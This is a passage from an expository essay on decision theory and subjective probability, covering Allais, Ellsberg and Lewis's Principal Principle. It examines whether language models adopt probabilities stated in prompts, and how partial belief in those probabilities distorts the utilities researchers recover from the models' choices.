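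The economist Jacques Drèze argued, beginning in 1961, that choices can reveal such credences only if the agent has some influence over which state occurs. Consider an archer who hits the target half the time when he shoots casually and three quarters of the time when he aims with care. To describe his choices with different credences, an observer must multiply his credence in a miss by some factor a and his credence in a hit by b, and divide his utilities in those states by the same factors. The credences must add up to 1 for both ways of shooting:

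½a + ½b = 1

¼a + ¾b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other credences fit. Baccelli's 2019 paper proves a general version of this result, assuming that influencing the outcome doesn't itself lower the agent's utility and that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on the act that yields it. Influence also creates a problem, because an archer who stands to win $100 for missing will miss on purpose. And it doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who cannot affect the operation. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* also lets agents choose both actions and bets, and shows how to identify from their choices the bets that have the same utility in every state.

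Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a repair that works without influence. They added a second set of preferences, over hypothetical lotteries that assign chances to the states as well as the prizes. Suppose the decision theorist asks the downhearted Mr. Smith to imagine that the operation has an even chance of success, and he is indifferent between getting $50 if it succeeds and $100 if it fails. Because the chances are equal, his indifference implies that a dollar is worth half as much to him after her death (½ × 50 = ½ × (100/2)). If he is also indifferent between these two bets on the real operation, his own credence in success must be ½.

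This repair requires Mr. Smith to put aside his opinion as a surgeon and adopt the number in the question. Researchers who state a probability in a prompt ask the same of a language model. In Karni and Schmeidler's theory, the agent must also compare lotteries that give the wife different chances of survival. Baccelli points out that no real choice corresponds to such a comparison, since nobody chooses between having one set of beliefs and another. He concludes that a complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* nevertheless defends the repaired credences. They can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when the agent's preferences look state-independent, as with the downhearted husband, and the paper argues that in such cases they represent the agent's beliefs better.

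How much the convention matters depends on what the observer wants to know. A ⅔ probability of rain predicts Clara's bets on taxi rides as well as ½ does, but it would mislead anyone who used it as a weather forecast. Utilities measured on the wheel are mostly unaffected, because doubling the value of every prize in the rain affects both sides of a standard gamble equally. But the observer can't tell from those utilities whether a given loss is worse for her on a wet day than on a dry one.

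### Utilities that depend on the chances used to measure them

Utilities become unreliable if the agent violates independence. In a common version of Allais's example, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, which violates independence.

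Let nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility m. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the first choice implies

m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so m > 10/11

and the second implies

0.10 > 0.11m, so m < 10/11

An observer who uses gambles close to certainty will conclude that the utility of $1 million is above 0.91, while one who uses small chances will conclude that it is below 0.91. Independence rules out this pattern because the two choices differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second.

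*A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* describes an agent that squares chances, giving a 0.7 chance of a prize a weight of 0.49. Suppose this agent values $1 million at half the value of $5 million. In Allais's first gamble, the 0.99 chance of at least $1 million has a weight of about 0.98, and the 0.10 chance of $5 million has a weight of 0.01. The gamble is therefore worth about 0.01 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the agent takes the certain $1 million, which is worth 0.5. In the second choice, it takes the 0.10 chance of $5 million over the 0.11 chance of $1 million, because 0.01 is more than 0.0121 × 0.5.

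A standard gamble gives a misleading utility for this agent. It is indifferent between $1 million and a 0.71 chance of $5 million, because 0.71² is about 0.5, so the observer records a utility of 0.71 for $1 million. Allais's first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.73. Since this is more than 0.71, the observer wrongly predicts that the agent will prefer the gamble to the certain million.

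An observer can still measure this agent's credences if the agent treats a credence of p like a known chance of p. A bet on rain then has a weight of p² and a spin for the same two prizes has a weight of q², so the weights are equal when q = p. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) discusses how to separate beliefs from attitudes to risk in this way, without the independence axiom that earlier derivations relied on.

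### Agents who prefer known odds

Ellsberg's examples concern people who treat the two kinds of odds differently. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Someone offered a prize for correctly naming the color of a ball drawn may not care which color to name for either urn, yet prefer to bet on the first urn. No credence in red for the second urn fits these preferences. A credence of ½ would make the two urns equally good, and any other credence would make one color in the second urn a better bet than either color in the first.

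Suppose this person, Emil, matches a bet on red from the second urn to a 0.4 chance on the wheel, and does the same for a bet on black. The method gives Emil a credence in red of 0.4 if the observer asks only about red, but 0.6 if the observer asks only about black. The observer has to ask about both colors to discover that the matching chances add up to only 0.8.

Emil also violates independence, but in a different way from Allais's subjects. Suppose a fair coin decides whether he bets on red or on black in the second urn. If we define mixtures state by state, as Fishburn did, this gives him an even chance of the prize whatever color comes out. Because that hedges against the unknown odds, the mixture is worth 0.5 to him. But each bet alone is worth 0.4 to him, so by independence their mixture should be worth 0.4 too.

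David Schmeidler's 1989 theory keeps acts that pay roulette lotteries, but it requires independence only when the acts cannot hedge one another. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain, two acts meet this condition if there are no two states where one act does better in the first than in the second and the other act does the reverse. A bet on red and a bet on black therefore fail the condition. The theory gives each event a weight instead of a probability, and the weight of "red or black" need not equal the weight of red plus the weight of black. Emil's weights could be 0.4 for red, 0.4 for black and 1 for "red or black".

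Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler, also in 1989, gave the agent a set of credences and had it value each act using the one that gives the lowest expected utility. If Emil's credences in red range from 0.4 to 0.6, he values a bet on red at 0.4 and a bet on black at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If an act pays a prize of utility 1 on red and 0.5 on black, he values it at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Schmeidler's weights give the same value, since the act pays 0.5 for certain and the extra 0.5 on red adds 0.4 × 0.5.

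Neither theory lets the observer measure belief alone. Baccelli notes that the weights and sets of credences inferred from choices appear to combine beliefs with attitudes such as a dislike of uncertainty. But agents like Emil are less exposed to the problem of state-dependent utility. Emil acts on credences of 0.4 and 0.6 when he bets on red, and on 0.6 and 0.4 when he bets on black. An observer who tries to rescale both pairs by the same factors gets two equations, as with the archer, and again the only solution leaves the credences unchanged. Baccelli's proof for such agents also assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on the act.

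Many of these theories still assume expected utility for known chances, which Allais's subjects violated. Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, object that real people violate both this assumption and backward induction, in which the agent first values the roulette lottery in each state and then values the act as if it paid those amounts. An experimenter who relies on both assumptions may mistake an ordinary distortion of known chances for a dislike of unknown ones.

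### Removing the second stage, or the wheel

A coin toss before the draw protects Emil only if he regards it as equivalent to a toss afterwards. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019) tested this equivalence, called reversal of order, in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*. Subjects bet on the combined result of a fair coin and a draw from an urn with unknown contents, and the timing of the draw, the toss and the decision varied. Reversal of order seemed to hold, but few subjects hedged, even though the opportunity was fairly obvious. This is a problem for theories in which people who dislike unknown odds should take a free hedge.

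Reversal of order is harder to defend when the agent can influence the state, which is why Drèze criticized it. Suppose a jockey has a 0.3 chance of winning on Merlin if he tries, and can always lose on purpose. A coin toss decides whether he gets a prize for winning or for losing. If he sees the toss before the race, he can ride accordingly, and his chance of the prize is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. If the toss comes after the race, his chance is 0.5.

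In *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013) let the agent randomize over actions before the state is known, as players do in game theory. They consider such choices easier to set up in an experiment than acts that pay lotteries. To carry over results from the Anscombe–Aumann framework, they assume that the agent is indifferent between two actions that give the same chances of every consequence in each state, an assumption that serves much of the same purpose as reversal of order.

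In Sarin and Wakker's single-stage version, an act pays an ordinary prize in each state, so the question of order doesn't arise. Its assumptions still exclude Allais's subjects, who do not maximize expected utility on the wheel, and Emil, whose matching chances do not add up the way probabilities must. They also exclude the cautious Mr. Smith, whose matching chances change with the stakes. They do not exclude the downhearted Mr. Smith or Clara with her taxi rides.

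Sarin and Wakker also derive their result from a dominance condition that looks weaker than adding up. If, for every prize better than the worst, the agent would rather bet on the event that yields it under an act than on the numbers that yield it on the wheel, the agent should prefer the act to the wheel gamble. If it is indifferent between the two bets for every such prize, it should be indifferent between the act and the gamble. Emil values a bet on red like a bet on 40 numbers on the wheel, and a bet on black like a bet on another 40. By the dominance condition, he should value an act that gives the same prize on red and on black like a gamble on 80 numbers. But one of the colors must come up, so the act gives the prize for certain. Emil must therefore either violate dominance or accept an 80% chance of the prize in place of a certain one, which is plainly foolish.

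*A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* replaces the wheel with "subjective mixtures". The observer needs only one event on which the agent cares to bet, such as rain, and need not know its probability. To find the prize z halfway in utility between a better prize x and a worse prize y, the observer proceeds as follows:

1. Find a prize c that the agent likes exactly as much as "x if it rains, z otherwise".
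2. Find a prize d that it likes exactly as much as "z if it rains, y otherwise".
3. Adjust z, and c and d with it, until the agent is indifferent between "x if it rains, y otherwise" and "c if it rains, d otherwise".

Let u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0, and let r be the weight that the agent gives to rain. At the point of indifference,

r = r·[r + (1 − r)·u(z)] + (1 − r)·r·u(z)

which simplifies to r·(1 − r) = 2r·(1 − r)·u(z), so u(z) = ½ whatever r is. Unlike Ramsey's method, this one works for any r other than 0 or 1. Repeating the procedure gives quarters, eighths and so on, and the observer can then mix acts state by state with no objective chance anywhere.

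The method finds the correct midpoints even for an agent who, like Emil, dislikes unknown odds. It requires a range of prizes that includes every midpoint, such as sums of money. The agent must also value two-prize bets by a weighted average of utilities, with the same weight for an event whatever the prizes. Since each midpoint depends on three earlier matches, small errors can accumulate in practice. State-independent utility is a convention here too. If money were worth twice as much to Clara in the rain, the method would still find the correct midpoints between sums of money, but it would give rain a weight of ⅔ instead of ½.

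## Can a probability written in a prompt be an objective chance for a language model?

Clara can count the numbers on the wheel, watch it spin and, if she wins, go to Japan. When a language model reads "there is a 70% chance of rain", there is usually no device behind the number for it to inspect, and nobody will draw a result after it answers. The model may also already know a good deal about rain. Whether it can treat the 70% as a known chance depends on how knowing a chance should affect an agent's beliefs.

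In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis (1980) asks how confident someone should be that a coin will land heads if she is sure of the chance. If Clara is sure that the chance of heads is 50% and knows nothing else relevant, her credence in heads should be 50%. Lewis says it should still be 50% if she learns that the coin's center of mass is off and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as she remains sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. The record is a reason to expect heads only because it is a reason to think the chance of heads is high, and Clara is already sure of the chance.

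Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an event, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and C(A | X and E) is the credence in A that a reasonable agent has given X and some further evidence E. E must be compatible with X and "admissible", which means that it bears on A only through A's chance. Lewis did not fully define admissibility, but he generally counted facts about the past as admissible, along with hypotheses about how chances depend on the past. Testimony from someone who saw the coin land is inadmissible. If a fairly reliable witness tells Clara that it fell heads, her credence in heads should be close to 100%, however sure she is that the chance was 50% before the toss. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* makes the same point with a crystal ball. Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, explains that the rule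 needs this restriction because if E includes the fact that A did not happen, the credence in A must be 0, whatever its chance was.

A known chance therefore screens off admissible evidence, which means that the evidence makes no further difference to an agent's credence once the agent is certain of the chance. Most of what a model has learned about rivers is admissible. If the model were certain that the town's chance of flooding was 10%, none of that admissible knowledge should affect its credence in a flood.

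The Principle does not require the model to be certain of the chance. In Lewis's last question, someone has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. The coin's record matters again for this person because it can shift the weights. A model may also have inadmissible evidence about past events. For example, if a prompt states a 30% chance that a certain candidate won an election, and the model learned the result in training, it has no reason to act on the 30%.

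### Three ways to take the number

In a prompt, "There is a 10% chance that a flood ruins the town" may be a stipulation, like the position given in a chess problem, in which case it makes no sense to ask whether the chance is really 10%. It may instead be testimony, which the model weighs against what it already believes about rivers and about the people who make such claims. Or the number may only trigger a calculation. Many textbook problems give a percentage and a sum of money and are solved by multiplying the two. A model trained on such problems may produce the product without forming any view of the town, even a hypothetical one.

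These readings predict different choices between building the flood barrier and taking the risk:

| | The stated chance rises to 20% | The prompt adds that the river floods every few years | The model drafts the town's plans for the year, with no sum to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | Full shift toward the barrier | No shift | The plans fit a 10% chance |
| Testimony | Partial shift | Shift toward the barrier | The plans fit a mixture of 10% and the model's own view |
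| Cue for a calculation | Full shift | No shift | The 10% may have no effect |

Capable models can treat a stated probability as either a stipulation or testimony, depending on the wording. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a probability of heads for a coin with an unknown bias. Some prompts attributed the figure to a source and mentioned how often that source had been right. Others gave an instruction, ranging from a plain "assume" to an order to treat the figure as exact regardless of any observations. The researchers then added the results of 16 new tosses and calculated how many tosses the original figure counted for in each model's answer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a source's figure counted for between 0.7 and 2.1 tosses, or at most about 12% of the combined weight after the 16 new tosses.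 None of the three models revised a figure they had been instructed to use.

The tosses are admissible evidence about the next toss, so a model instructed to use a probability answers like someone who is certain of the chance. Three open Qwen models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, gave the instructed probability in all 500 answers. When the figure came from a source instead, the models differed in how they used it. One most often ignored it and used the tosses alone, another usually calculated how likely the source was to be right, and the third often mixed the figure with the tosses according to the source's stated accuracy.

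Small models sometimes repeat a number that has little effect on anything else they do. When Li and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, its answer followed the source's figure almost exactly. But the figure had almost no effect on the probability the model gave heads when it continued with the next outcome. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had found something similar in older models. When prompts stated how often a coin lands heads, models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. As few as three example flips brought Llama-3.1-8B noticeably closer to the right distribution. This is the reverse of screening off, although a model that continues a list of flips may be imitating such lists rather than forming an expectation about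 the coin.

Prompts used to measure utilities often fall between Li and colleagues' two wordings. For example, "There is a 10% chance that a flood ruins the town" includes no source or instruction. Its placement inside one of the options suggests that it is a stipulation, but a model that knows about floods could easily take it as a forecast.

### A test of adoption

The Principle implies a test that works without knowing which reading the model has taken. If X is the proposition that the chance of a flood is 10%, then for any admissible evidence E and E′,

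C(flood | X and E) = C(flood | X and E′) = 0.10

A researcher can keep the stated 10% chance of a flood fixed and vary the rest of the prompt. One version adds that the river has not flooded in living memory, and another adds that it floods every few years. In each version, the researcher raises the price of the barrier until the model declines to buy it.

Suppose a model counts the ruin of the town as equally bad as spending $40 million, and counts smaller sums in proportion. If it adopts the stated chance of 10%, it will pay up to 0.10 × $40 million = $4 million in both versions. Another model with the same values gives equal weight to the stated chance and its own credence in a flood, which is 2% for the quiet river and 20% for the other. It acts on a probability of 6% for the quiet river, so it will pay up to $2.4 million, and on 15% for the other, so it will pay up to $6 million.

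The river's history might also change how bad a flood would be, for instance because people who expect floods keep their valuables upstairs. To check for this, the researcher can describe a flood that has already happened and ask the model what sum of money would be an equal loss. The researcher also needs to vary the stated chance while keeping the history the same, since a model that picks Option A whatever the stated chance would otherwise pass. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, but it records the probabilities that models report, which could differ from the ones their choices reflect.

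Failing the test can be reasonable. If a town floods every third spring, anyone who reads that it has a 10% chance of flooding should question where the figure came from. But the researcher then cannot treat the stated chance as a known probability.

A model that has adopted the stated probability must pass this test, but passing does not prove that the model believes it. A spreadsheet that multiplies the loss by 0.10 passes every version, because it has no cell for the river's history. This is harmless for the arithmetic of a standard gamble, which only requires choices that weight the outcomes by 10% and 90%. It matters when the researcher wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere. If the number only triggered a calculation, the model may have used values suited to an exercise, and these may be a poor guide to how it would spend a real town's money.

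### Does a language model have credences?

A stated probability can compete with a model's own credence only if the model has one. The best behavioral evidence that capable models do comes from Smolin and Wilder, who asked models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases from kidney screening, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a single hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept these results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

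*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) offers possible grounds for such skepticism. On a "mentalist" view, credences are real mental states that help to cause behavior. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have them but consider the evidence inconclusive, because a model might succeed at the same tasks by tracking statistical patterns in language. They also doubt that the usual techniques would measure such credences correctly. For example, how consistently a model answers a repeated question depends partly on its temperature, a randomness setting that the user chooses. On the rival "behaviorist" view, credences only summarize consistent choices. The Anscombe–Aumann theorem establishes credences only in this behaviorist sense, so doubts about inner states don't affect the theorem, though they do affect attempts to explain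 a model's choices by its credences.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are skeptical about behavior as a guide. A model cannot collect its winnings from a bet, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. They propose to look inside the network for a representation of truth, and they set four standards that it should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree:

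- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- Uniformity: it takes the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write, so altering it changes the output.

Some early attempts to find such a representation failed badly. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that identified true statements of common facts with over 80% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not".

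An imaginary town has no real chance of flooding, so the accuracy standard cannot apply, but the other standards can. A model that believes the stated 10% should represent "1 in 10" in the same way, give "no flood" 90%, treat a 10% chance of illness similarly, and choose differently if someone alters the representation. Evidence of this kind would distinguish a model that has the belief from the spreadsheet, while no list of choices about the barrier could. Smolin and Wilder's results make it reasonable to attribute credences to capable models when the aim is to predict their answers, but it is still an open question whether inner states of the right kind produce those answers.

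### Whose credence is it?

A researcher may run thousands of prompts at once, one stating a 10% chance of flooding and another stating 40%. If "the model" means the trained network, it cannot have adopted both probabilities as its credence. It is more natural to attribute each credence to a single conversation, and the background knowledge about rivers to the network that all the conversations share.

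To measure how much conversations can differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those after another, so the conversations also had a good deal in common.

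We may also need to consider the character a model is playing, such as its usual helpful assistant or a mayor the prompt tells it to play. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares views on which the mind belongs to a conversation with a view on which it consists of the mechanisms in the network that produce a given character. The same character can have contradictory beliefs in simultaneous conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger, on the network-based view, than a person believing different things at different times.

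The question is harder to avoid when a researcher fits a utility scale, because the researcher pools choices from many conversations and assumes that the utilities stay the same while the adopted credences change with every prompt. The assumption is plausible for a single character under similar instructions. But if some prompts cast the model as a mayor, the scale may reflect the mayor's priorities as well as the mayor's beliefs.

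### Is adoption cheap?

A prompt can stipulate that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, or even that pigs fly, and a capable model will generally accept the premise. Li and colleagues' results with instructed probabilities support this. But accepting a premise for the sake of argument is different from acting on it. A student who answers an exam question about a biased coin would not bet her rent on the answer. The two are hard to tell apart in a forced-choice prompt, because the model can only write "A" or "B".

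A longer task could separate them. Suppose the 10% appears in a briefing, and the model then runs a simulated town's budget for a year, with the option to buy the river's flood records. If the model is certain that the chance is 10%, the records can't help it judge how likely a flood is, because admissible evidence cannot change its credence. A reliable advance report of whether the river will flood would still be worth buying. If the model uses 10% in every calculation but pays for the records to check the figure, it has accepted the number without fully acting on it.

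*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines how a model internally represents what is factual. These representations hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, but changed much more after conversations in which the model itself seemed to have played a role. The comparison used only two stories and did not test probabilities or choices. If stated chances work in the same way, a model given an openly hypothetical prompt may do the arithmetic correctly without changing how it represents the risk of floods. A realistic task would be a better guide to how the model acts, but it would also give the model more reason to treat the 10% as a claim that could be false.

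## How wrong are the recovered utilities if the stated odds are only partly believed?

Economists had already faced this problem with human subjects. Experimenters usually state the odds and assume that people accept them. In 1989 the economist W. Kip Viscusi proposed that people instead treat stated odds as imperfect information, and act on an average of the stated probability and their own prior estimate. His prospective reference theory still assumes that people maximize expected utility, and changes only the probabilities they use.

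Let p be the stated probability and r the agent's prior, which is its credence in the event before it reads the number. The adoption weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share that the stated probability has in the credence q on which the agent acts:

q = w·p + (1 − w)·r

An agent with w = 1 adopts the stated probability, and one with w = 0 ignores it. We can think of w as the stated probability's share of the agent's total evidence. If the agent treats the stated probability as worth eight observations and its prior as worth two, w is 8/10 = 0.8. With a prior of 50%, it then acts on 18% when the prompt states 10%, and on 82% when the prompt states 90%.

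Viscusi applied the theory to Allais's choices. In its simplest version, the prior treats all the listed outcomes of a gamble as equally likely, but the agent fully believes a stated certainty. Suppose w is 0.8 and the agent values $1 million at 0.8 of the value of $5 million. In Allais's first gamble, the agent acts on about 15% for $5 million, 78% for $1 million and 7% for nothing, instead of the stated 10%, 89% and 1%. The gamble is worth 0.15 + 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.77, which is less than 0.8, so the agent takes the certain million. In the second choice, it acts on 19% for the $1 million and 18% for the $5 million, and it prefers the larger prize because 0.18 is more than 0.19 × 0.8. The agent maximizes expected utility in both choices, but a researcher who assumes it fully adopts the stated odds will conclude that it violates independence.

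### The error in a standard gamble

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model values a new library for a small town. The best outcome is a new hospital, with utility 1, and the worst is no new building, with utility 0. The prompt offers a choice between the library for certain and a lottery in which the state government pays for the hospital with probability p and nothing is built otherwise. The model's own utility for the library is 0.7.

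The model is indifferent when its credence in getting the hospital is 0.7. But the researcher sees only the stated probability and records that as the library's utility. If we set q equal to the true utility u and solve for p, we get

p = (u − (1 − w)·r)/w

and the error is

p − u = ((1 − w)/w)·(u − r)

With w = 0.8, the error is a quarter of the distance between the true utility, here 0.7, and the prior. If the model's prior that a government will fund such a project is r = 0.5, the researcher records 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75. If the prior is only 0.1, the researcher records 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85. A lower prior raises the stated odds at which the model will give up the library, and the researcher misreads this pessimism about funding as a stronger preference for the library.

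| True utility | Recorded if the prior is 0.5 | Recorded if the prior is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | No switching point |

The last entry is blank because, with a prior of 0.1, even a stated probability of 100% gives the model a credence of only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model will keep any outcome worth more than that rather than gamble, so the researcher cannot measure utilities above 0.82. If the model takes 100% literally but discounts 99%, every outcome worth more than about 0.81 has its switching point between 99% and 100%, and the researcher still cannot tell these outcomes apart. The model would also give up an outcome worth less than 0.02 for a gamble with a stated probability of zero.

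The error grows quickly as the adoption weight w falls. The factor (1 − w)/w rises from 0.11 when w is 0.9 to 1 when w is 0.5. At w = 0.5, a true utility of 0.7 with a prior of 0.5 comes out as 0.9.

If w and r are the same in every prompt, partial belief preserves the relative spacing of outcomes between the two ends of the scale, because it multiplies each outcome's distance from r by 1/w. Suppose the library is worth 0.7, a playground 0.5 and a bus shelter 0.3. With w = 0.8 and a prior of 0.1, the researcher records 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35, so the three are still equally spaced. Only comparisons with the ends of the scale are distorted. The hospital, at the top, is 0.3 better than the library, but the researcher finds a gap of 0.15.

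The recovered utilities can even be in the wrong order if the prior differs from one prompt to another. Suppose the researcher also measures a swimming pool, worth 0.75, with a prompt in which the hospital depends on a private donor, and the model's prior that the donor will pay is 0.5. The pool's recorded utility is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.81, which is below the library's 0.85, though the model prefers the pool. A researcher who knew w and r for each prompt could correct the error using u = w·p + (1 − w)·r, but they would then have already solved most of the original problem.

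The error also affects credences that the researcher measures against the same stated chances. Suppose the model's credence that the mayor will be re-elected is 0.7. If its prior for the hospital grant is 0.1, it matches a bet on her winning to a stated chance of 0.85 and a bet on her losing to 0.35. These add up to 1.2, so the consistency check that Sarin and Wakker recommend would expose the error. If the prior is 0.5, the matching chances are 0.75 and 0.25, which pass the check even though both are wrong. With the same prior, the check would catch the error in a race with three candidates. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would match stated chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to only 0.875. But the researcher might well attribute that shortfall to a dislike of unknown odds like Emil's.

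Predictions that combine a credence with a utility are affected by the errors in both. Suppose the town gets the library only if the mayor wins. The bet is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to the model, slightly less than a playground for certain. With a prior of 0.1, the researcher calculates 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 for the bet and 0.60 for the playground, and confidently predicts the wrong choice.

### Doubting every option and doubting only the gamble

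A model may also doubt the scenario as a whole. It may think it unlikely, for instance, that anyone will build anything because of its answer. Let c be its credence that somebody will carry out whichever option it picks, and let z be what happens otherwise. Choosing A is then worth

c·EU(A) + (1 − c)·u(z)

and choosing B is worth the same with EU(B) in place of EU(A). The second term is common to both, so the difference between the options shrinks to c times its original size but keeps its sign. As long as c is above zero and the same for both options, the model switches at the same stated probability as a model with no doubts, and the standard gamble gives the right utility.

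The doubt does matter if the model's choices are noisy. A common formula for noisy choice gives the probability of picking A over B as 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is A's expected utility minus B's and k measures how consistently the model chooses. With k = 10 and d = 0.2, the model picks A 88% of the time. If it believes that its choice takes effect only half the time, d falls to 0.1 and it picks A 73% of the time. Researchers who fit utilities to choice frequencies, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would still rank the outcomes correctly. But if they compared this model with a more trusting one, they might conclude that it cares less about the outcomes.

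Doubt about the gamble alone does not cancel. Suppose the model is sure that the town will get the playground if it chooses the playground, but has a credence of only 0.8 that the draw for the hospital is genuine. If the draw is a sham, the town gets nothing. The model's credence in the hospital is then 0.8p, and for a playground worth 0.5 it is indifferent when

0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.625

The researcher records 0.625 instead of 0.5. This is the earlier formula with a prior of zero, and no outcome worth more than 0.8 has a switching point. If the model doubted the playground equally, the condition would be 0.8p = 0.8 × 0.5, and the researcher would record the correct 0.5. If it doubted only the playground, the researcher would record 0.4. In most prompts the model probably doubts the gamble more, since it has to trust both a promise and a number.

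Economists who use surveys to put a value on health programs have encountered both kinds of doubt. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, describe three things people may do when a survey contradicts what they believe. They may adopt the survey's information, reject the scenario and choose to buy nothing, or accept the scenario but adjust some detail to fit their own case without saying so. For example, a man whose relatives developed heart disease at 50 may read that his own would start at 70, but answer as if it would start at 50. Someone who buys nothing because the program sounds implausible has doubted one option and trusted the other, so the researcher learns little from the refusal about how much that person values health.

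Cameron and colleagues measured such adjustments with a follow-up question. Their survey offered American adults blood-test programs that would reduce the risk of particular illnesses, and stated when each illness would begin. After each choice, it asked people when they thought they would start to benefit. The researchers then estimated what people would have paid if they had accepted the stated timing. For a 60-year-old facing a long, fatal illness that starts at once, this correction raised the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk from less than $1 to $6.93. For illnesses 20 years away, almost all the values fell. *Valuing publicly sponsored research projects* applies a similar correction to odds instead of dates. Its survey stated the risk that a public program would fail, and its model of people's choices allowed for respondents who did not fully accept that risk or did not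 pay attention to it.

### How far people believe stated odds

The version of Viscusi's theory with an equal prior for every listed outcome predicts that an agent can prefer a worse gamble because it splits one prize into two, each with its own share of the prior. This odd prediction makes the theory easier to test. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is better than a gamble with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. But if the weight w on the stated odds is 0.8, the agent acts on a credence of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.18 for the first gamble's prize, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.107 for each of the second gamble's two prizes. If each extra dollar has the same value to the agent, it values the first gamble at $18 and the second at about $21.

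In *Prospective reference theory*, Jaspersen, König-Kersting and Ragin (2026) built an experiment around the pattern of dominated choices that Viscusi's theory predicts. A dominated option is one that is plainly worse than another on offer. The dominated choices that subjects made fitted the theory better than they fitted rival models. Subjects who were more prone to anchoring, in which a number that happens to be at hand pulls a person's estimate toward it, also tended to respond less to differences in likelihood. Jaspersen and colleagues suggest that some of them were relying on a mental shortcut rather than carefully weighing the evidence. An adoption weight below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a person or model distrusts the stated odds, since it may only mean that they put little effort into using them.

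Surveys about people's own health measure the weight given to stated odds more directly. In *Risk Perception, Learning, and Willingness to Pay to Reduce Heart Disease Risk*, Dickie, Adamowicz and colleagues (2022) asked 2,204 American adults to mark their chance of developing heart disease before age 75 on a grid of 100 squares. The survey then gave the national average of 27 in 100, with separate figures by sex, smoking, body weight and other risk factors, and let people revise their answers. On average, people gave the new figures a weight of 0.504 and their first answers a weight of 0.496.

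If people give the stated odds a weight of 0.5, the error in a standard gamble would equal the distance between the utility and the prior. But that weight is an average, and only about 47% of the people revised their answers at all. They also had good reason not to fully adopt the stated number, because they knew things about their own families and habits that a national average could not reflect. People have less prior knowledge about a lottery that an experimenter has just made up, so 0.5 is probably too low for most laboratory gambles.

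Some people do not average at all. Rheinberger and Hammitt (2018), in *Dinner with Bayes*, asked people to estimate their risk of illness from food before and after telling them the average risk. About a quarter either ignored the information completely or revised their beliefs in a way inconsistent with Bayesian learning. Even in the heart disease survey, the estimated weights on the smoking figures were negative, so if anything people moved away from those figures.

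The probabilities people report after reading a stated figure may also differ from the ones they act on. *Behavioral Probabilities* (Viscusi and Evans, 2006) estimated people's utilities together with the probabilities that seemed to guide their decisions, and found that new risk information influenced those probabilities more than the reported ones. The weight of 0.504 comes from reports, so it may understate the weight that the same figures would have in a choice. For a language model, the difference could be in either direction, and asking it for a probability is no substitute for estimating w from its choices.

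### The probability weighting function

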